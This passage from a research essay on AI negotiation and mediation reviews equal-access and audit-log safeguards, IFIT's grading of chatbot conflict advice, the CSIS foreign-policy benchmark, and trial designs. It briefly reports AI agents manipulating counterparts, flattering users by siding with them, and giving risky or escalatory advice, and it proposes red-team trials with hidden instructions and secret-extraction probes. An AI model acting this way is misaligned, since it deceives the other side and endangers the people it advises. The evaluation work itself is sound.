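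- **Scaffolding.** Better scaffolding could get more out of existing models, though in PieArena it mostly helped the weaker ones, and the forced trade-offs in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment didn't help. Forethought accepts that the next model may make such work obsolete, and thinks it can still be worthwhile during a critical period.
- **Compute.** As AI takes over more research, progress on a tool will depend on how much computing power its developers get. Advocates could ask AI companies and governments to reserve some for mediation and verification. The companies would be giving up computing power they could use for more profitable work.
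- **Adoption.** Teams could build better interfaces, earn a reputation for reliability and prepare institutions to use the tools. This may matter most in diplomacy, where a foreign ministry can reject a good system simply because it doesn't know who made it.

Forethought sees an advantage in speeding up helpful applications, because a group can do so without anyone's permission, while delaying harmful ones often requires broad agreement. But this also means that if ten groups consider releasing a confidential commitment tool and nine judge it too dangerous, the tenth can still release it, perhaps only because it is the most optimistic of the ten.

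### Whom each design favours

The four designs in the table could all use the same language model, but they distribute its benefits very differently.

| Design | Who gains most | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser for one side | The party with the better model, data and staff | The other side loses without noticing |
| Advisers for every side | Parties that could not otherwise afford one | All sides get better at misreporting |
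| Shared mediator | All parties, if it is impartial | Whoever controls it knows everyone's limits |
| Public drafting tool | Small delegations and outside observers | It can't find deals that depend on secrets |

Public drafting tools are the safest kind to develop faster. A tool like NegotiateCOP gives small delegations support that large ones already have, and it's little use to a cartel because the material it searches is public. Shared mediators could do more good, but they need testing first on small disputes, where a leak or a biased proposal would do little damage. One-sided advisers for rich governments and large companies don't need charitable support. But for a poor country facing a well-equipped opponent, an adviser may do more for fairness than a mediator that treats both sides alike.

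### What safeguards cost

Equal access is the most obvious remedy for unequal agents. The organizers of a negotiation could offer every party the same adviser, trained staff and enough computing time. This helps most when one party would otherwise have no such support, but the stronger party can still use a better private system, and this is hard to check. The same model can also perform differently under different instructions. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the two sides divided the gain differently from one negotiation to another, and the principals' instructions about how patient to be accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design could explain. Equal access therefore has to include help with setting up the agent. If every party uses the same supplier, that supplier also gains power.

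Audit logs record what each agent received, said and accepted. They would show a buyer's delegate revealing its budget, or a seller's delegate trying to manipulate it, as happened in the MIT competition. They wouldn't expose A's false scores in Adjusted Winner, since a report of 51, 11 and 38 looks the same as an honest one. Complete logs also contain the secrets the parties wanted to protect, and negotiators may confide less in a system that keeps such logs. The parties could encrypt the logs, each hold half of the key, and open them only in a dispute. A party that had cheated could then refuse to provide its half, so the contract would need to let a court or arbitrator treat refusal as evidence against it.

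For companies, disclosure to regulators is the best protection against collusion. Rivals that use the same mediator could be required to tell a competition authority who takes part, which subjects they discuss and what they agree. The authority wouldn't normally need their reservation values. Disclosure would make some lawful cooperation slower and more expensive, and a leak could damage the companies. A cartel would not disclose its mediator, but investigators could treat the use of an undisclosed mediator as a warning sign. Governments negotiating with each other have no regulator above them, but parliamentary committees could review their own government's use of AI, as some already review intelligence agencies.

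Limits on secrecy should depend on what the secret protects. Keeping a party's reservation value (the worst terms it would accept) confidential prevents exploitation, while hiding the fact that competitors are negotiating mostly helps them avoid the law. A sensible default for companies is to keep reservation values private but disclose the participants and the final terms. Applied to governments, the same default would have ruled out Robert Kennedy's secret concession on the missiles in Turkey. Governments could instead seal such terms and publish them after a fixed number of years, although voters would learn of a bad bargain only after the people who made it had left office.

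## What has been tested and what data are missing

A government choosing among these designs and safeguards has almost no evidence of how they performed in earlier negotiations. Researchers have mostly tested AI on simulated disputes, and the two projects closest to diplomacy ask a model one question and assess its answer.

### Advice for people in conflict zones

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which Mark Freeman directs, has twice graded the advice that chatbots give people caught up in a conflict. The first study, *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025), put three situations from IFIT's work in Syria, Sudan and Mexico to six free chatbots. Two teams of five IFIT researchers graded the 18 answers on ten criteria, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer.

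An answer earned 10 points for a "strong yes" on a criterion, 5 for a "yes", 0 for a "no" and −5 for a "strong no". Totals could range from −50 to 100, and the pass mark was 50, equal to a "yes" on every criterion. The study's web page describes a scale of 0 to 10 for each criterion, but the published dataset, IFIT's *AI on the Frontline* (2025), includes the −5 score.

A year later, IFIT tested the same six products on the same three situations and reported the new scores in *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026).

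| Chatbot | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 |

No chatbot passed in either year, but the averages are better than they look. A "no" scores 0 and a "yes" scores 5, so the average was about halfway from "no" to "yes" in 2025 and about three-quarters of the way in 2026.

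The chatbots tested in 2025 scored lowest on asking questions. They averaged 0.1 out of 10 for asking about the user's goals and 0.2 for asking about the context, compared with 5.7 for putting local people first. IFIT's *From Prompt to Peace* (2025) describes one model that recommended contacting Arab, Christian and Turkmen leaders in Aleppo without asking whether that would be safe. Another told a civic leader to "stay visible, organised, and persistent" without mentioning that this could be fatal. Several asked only whether the user wanted a draft statement.

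The 2025 versions were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek-V3. IFIT named the products but not the versions when it announced the 2026 results, which makes Gemini's decline hard to interpret. The decline could also be partly chance. Each chatbot's score is based on three answers, so changing one grade from "yes" to "no" lowers the score by about 1.7 points. Gemini's drop of 7.2 points amounts to four or five such changes among 30 grades.

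In August 2025 IFIT also tested a simple remedy by adding a paragraph to the user's message that told the chatbots to follow basic conflict resolution practices. According to IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025), the average score rose by 17.3 points. ChatGPT's score rose from 24.8 to 59.7 and DeepSeek's from 20.7 to 50.3, while the other four chatbots still failed. About 11 of the 17 points came from asking about goals, asking about context and warning of risks.

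IFIT drew the added instructions from its own grading criteria, so the models were in effect told how they would be graded. The test shows that they could ask sensible questions but usually didn't unless told to. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the test's dataset, IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025), covers only Syria and Mexico, while the original scores include Sudan. Even so, adding one paragraph of instructions raised ChatGPT's score by 35 points, compared with 22 points from a year of updates.

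All 18 answers in the first study came from LLMs, so there is no human score on the same rubric. Freeman says a human mediator would find the chatbots' behaviour unthinkable. That may be right, but a busy mediator replying to one message from a stranger might also skip some of the ten steps. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* describes a study that did include a human comparison. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 LLMs giving advice on personal disputes took the user's side 49 percent more often than people did.

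Even a chatbot with a perfect score might be a poor adviser in a negotiation. It earns points for asking what the user wants, but the test ends before the user replies, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot would use the answer well. No opponent responds to the advice either. A real adviser would also have to change its recommendations as events changed, for example if a ceasefire collapsed, and keep the user's secrets throughout. IFIT also didn't measure whether people who followed such advice got a better deal or stayed safer.

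### Choices in a foreign-policy crisis

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from CSIS and Scale AI (2025) tested what models recommend to governments. Experts wrote 400 short scenarios, each with two or three possible responses. There were 100 scenarios on each of four topics: escalating a dispute, intervening abroad, cooperating with other states and forming alliances. In one scenario, a state wants land that an old border treaty gave to its neighbour, and can either accept the border or send in troops.

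The researchers created 66,473 questions by swapping different countries into the scenarios, and put them to seven models in late 2024. They averaged the answers within each scenario before comparing models, so a scenario with 1,500 versions counted as much as one with 50.

When the choice was between force and no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B chose force more than 40 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers added a middle option, Gemini mostly chose to threaten force instead of using it. The models generally recommended force more often to the United States and Britain than to China or Russia. Differences between models were statistically significant only for escalation.

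CSIS has updated the benchmark once, in *Hawkish AI?* (April 2025), which added DeepSeek-V3 and found it among the more aggressive models. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published a conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, in May 2026 with the same eight models, all of them old by then. Newer models could easily behave differently. In the original test, two sizes of the same Llama model differed by 26 percentage points in how often they chose force over the two milder options.

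Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their questions have no correct answers. A state facing invasion may be right to fight, so a model that rarely chooses force doesn't necessarily have better judgment. The multiple-choice format also leaves out bargaining. In one question, South Korea notices Brazil mobilizing after failed talks and can start a war, threaten war or give in. One model proposed renewed diplomacy with defences ready, but said it would choose the threat if it had to pick from the list. The researchers recorded a threat, although a mediator would have been more interested in the model's own proposal.

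Models may also behave differently in an extended crisis than when answering a single question. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that a researcher had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini simulate nuclear crises, and that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. The researcher called Claude "a calculating hawk", although an earlier Claude was one of the least aggressive models in the CSIS benchmark. The two tests used models and rules too different for a direct comparison, but a model's answers to a questionnaire are not a safe basis for predicting its conduct in a long negotiation.

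### Why evidence from real talks is scarce

Governments keep their negotiating instructions secret. The United States normally classifies such records for up to 25 years, and some for longer. Companies usually sign a confidentiality agreement before mediation begins. According to Yun and colleagues, most tests of AI mediators cover only a few kinds of dispute because of privacy and legal sensitivity. Even a complete transcript rarely contains the parties' true reservation values.

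If two states sign a treaty after using an AI mediator, nobody can observe whether they would have signed it anyway, or signed a better one, without the mediator. With hundreds of similar disputes, researchers can compare a group that used the mediator with a group that didn't, but a negotiation like Camp David happens only once, so there is no comparison group.

It can also take years to judge whether an agreement has succeeded. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new power reactors. An evaluator might have called the deal a success after five years, but by the tenth year it had collapsed.

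Archives of signed agreements, such as the one CSIS used for its Ukraine drafts, omit the talks that failed, which can reverse the conclusion drawn from them. Suppose 100 negotiations succeed and 100 fail, and that negotiators discuss foreign monitors in 80 of the successes and 90 of the failures. If a model is trained only on the successes, monitors appear in 80 percent of its data, and it may well recommend them. But talks that included monitors succeeded 80 times out of 170, or 47 percent, while talks without them succeeded 20 times out of 30, or 67 percent. Monitors might do harm, or negotiators may turn to them mainly in the most hostile disputes. Researchers would need the records of the failures to tell which.

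### How many negotiations a trial would need

Suppose that half of all negotiations end in agreement without AI, and that a good AI mediator would raise this to 60 percent. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect where none exists, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The number of negotiations needed in each group is then approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

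where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of agreement, 1.96 reflects the 5 percent risk and 0.84 reflects the 80 percent chance. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, this gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 negotiations in each group and 770 in total. If AI raised the rate to 70 percent, 91 in each group would be enough. If it raised the rate only to 55 percent, each group would need about 1,562, or more than 3,100 in total.

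There are too few peace talks to reach these numbers. CSIS's archive has 333 agreements over 30 years, about 11 a year. Even if an equal number of talks failed, making about 22 a year, it would take 35 years to reach 770. Every government would also have to agree to be randomly assigned to negotiate with or without the AI.

A finer measure than "deal or no deal" can reduce the number of negotiations a study needs. Suppose researchers score each negotiation from 0 to 100 for how much of the possible gain the parties captured, counting failed talks as zero, and the scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. Detecting a 10-point improvement would then take 2 × 7.85 × 30²/10², or about 142 negotiations in each group. But researchers could calculate these scores only if the parties told them how much they valued each outcome.

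### What the substitutes leave out

Simulated parties are the fastest substitute for real ones, since LLMs could complete 770 negotiations in an afternoon. Yun and colleagues checked whether their simulated parties acted out the temperaments in their instructions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with 87 percent accuracy. That shows the model can play an angry person recognizably, but not that an angry company director would respond to a mediator in the same way.

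The agreeableness that Cheng's team found could also make simulated parties settle too easily. If this raised settlement rates by the same amount for every mediator, say 20 points, the difference between two mediators would stay the same. But the bias might be larger for some mediators than for others. For example, a warm summary of both sides' feelings might lead an LLM to settle but irritate a minister. Researchers can check for this by running some of the same cases with people and seeing whether the mediators rank in the same order.

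Experiments such as PieArena give students a score for each issue. This provides data on human negotiators, and researchers can calculate the joint gain exactly because they wrote the scores. But a student who reads that issue X is worth 70 points skips one of the hardest parts of a real negotiation, which is finding out what an organization wants when its own departments disagree. The student also doesn't risk losing an election over the result, as a political leader might.

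The published cases that researchers use to test models may already be in the models' training data. Almost any current LLM could propose a demilitarized Sinai from memory if asked to mediate between Egypt and Israel in 1978. Yun and colleagues' cases are less likely to be memorized because an LLM rewrote them, but they still come from disputes described on the public web. Researchers could detect memorization by changing a case so that the famous answer is wrong, for instance by making Israel care more about the Sinai's oil fields than about its own security.

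Keeping the questions secret also helps, because models are then less likely to have trained on them. Jensen and colleagues have withheld most of their scenarios for this reason, though outsiders then can't check how good the questions are. IFIT released its prompts, grading criteria and all the chatbots' answers in December 2025, so some of the models it graded in 2026 may have trained on them.

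AI graders have related problems. In Yun and colleagues' experiment, the model that played the parties also graded how far they had agreed. Its grades matched human experts' grades fairly well, but both were judging conversations between LLMs. A grader that shares the simulated parties' habits of speech may mistake a real person's polite evasion for consent. No grader, human or AI, can tell from a transcript which undiscussed deals the parties would have accepted. AI graders are better suited to narrow tasks that people can spot-check, such as counting how often a mediator repeats a confidential figure.

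### A feasible sequence of tests

Researchers could begin where mistakes do no harm and move gradually towards real decisions. They could start with closed historical cases whose records never reached the internet, such as those in a company's old contract files or newly declassified cables. They would give the AI system the documents up to a certain date, ask it to estimate each side's priorities, predict each side's next move and propose a package of terms, and then compare its answers with the later documents. About half the cases should be negotiations that failed. This test could show whether a system understands a dispute, but not whether the parties would have accepted a package that nobody offered them.

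The next step is a silent trial, in which the system runs alongside real talks but the negotiators don't see its output. Hospitals sometimes test new diagnostic programs this way. The system would read what one delegation reads and seal its recommendations before each round. If it gives ten clauses an 80 percent chance of acceptance and the other side accepts about eight, its confidence is probably justified. The trial would also show how often the system invents facts and how long staff need to check its work. The trial couldn't show whether the advice helps, because nobody would act on it. A government could run such a trial alone and in secret, so this may be the first test that diplomats accept.

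Researchers need random assignment to find out whether AI changes results, and commercial disputes are the obvious place for it. Insurers, online marketplaces and large buyers handle enough small disputes to fill a trial of 770. Once both sides had consented, researchers would randomly assign each dispute to an AI mediator or the usual procedure.

Researchers testing AI mediation would have to count every dispute they assigned to it, including those that dropped out. Suppose 85 of the 385 disputes in the AI group drop out as soon as the parties learn that the mediator is software, and 180 of the other 300 end in agreement. The success rate is 60 percent among the disputes that stayed but only 47 percent for the whole group, which is worse than the 50 percent expected without AI. A good result would apply to similar disputes between companies, but it would be weaker evidence about states,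 which usually have no court to turn to if talks fail.

Howard Raiffa, who studied negotiation at Harvard, suggested in the 1980s that parties let an outsider try to improve a deal they had already signed. An AI mediator could do this with little effort. If A and B have signed an even split of X and Y, worth 50 points to each, it could offer them the trade worth 70 to each. If either refused, the signed deal would stand. If both accepted, that would be direct evidence of a joint gain, and no one would need to estimate scores. This test couldn't show that AI helps parties reach an initial deal, and parties who expected a second round might hold something back in the first.

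People who volunteer for a trial may behave better than a real opponent would, so researchers also need to recruit some participants who will cheat. Researchers could pay them to misreport their priorities, hide instructions in their messages, or probe for the other side's limit. In other runs, one side would get a weaker model. Comparing these runs with ones where both sides are honest and use the same model would show how much one side gains from cheating or from a stronger model, and how much the other side loses. Researchers should run early versions with invented secrets before the commercial trial, because the companies in that trial would give the system real ones.

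A test without any leaks would not prove that a system is safe. If 300 attempts to extract a secret all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. An intelligence service would also try methods that the testers hadn't thought of.

### Measuring gain, fairness, leaks and durability

A single success score would hide important differences between deals. Moving from the even split of 50 points each to a package worth 85 to A and 35 to B raises the total from 100 to 120, but B loses 15 points, so it isn't a joint gain. Researchers should report how often deals leave at least one party better off and neither worse off. They should separately report how the parties divide the improvement, and whether the poorer party or the one with the weaker model regularly gets less.

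Leaks need to be measured separately from satisfaction, because both parties can be pleased with a deal even when one has learned the other's limit (its reservation value). Researchers could ask each party to guess the other's limit before and after the talks, with a small prize for accuracy. If the guesses improved more with an AI mediator than with a human one, the AI would probably be revealing information about those limits, even if no confidential number appeared in the transcript.

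The durability of agreements takes the longest to measure. Suppose human mediators settle 50 percent of disputes and 90 percent of those agreements still work after three years, while an AI settles 60 percent and 75 percent of its agreements still work. The AI settles more disputes, but after three years each method has a working agreement in 45 percent of them. Comparing only the signed deals would be biased against the AI, because some of its failed agreements may be in hard cases that a human mediator would never have settled. Researchers should therefore follow every dispute in the trial for three years, including those that ended without a deal.
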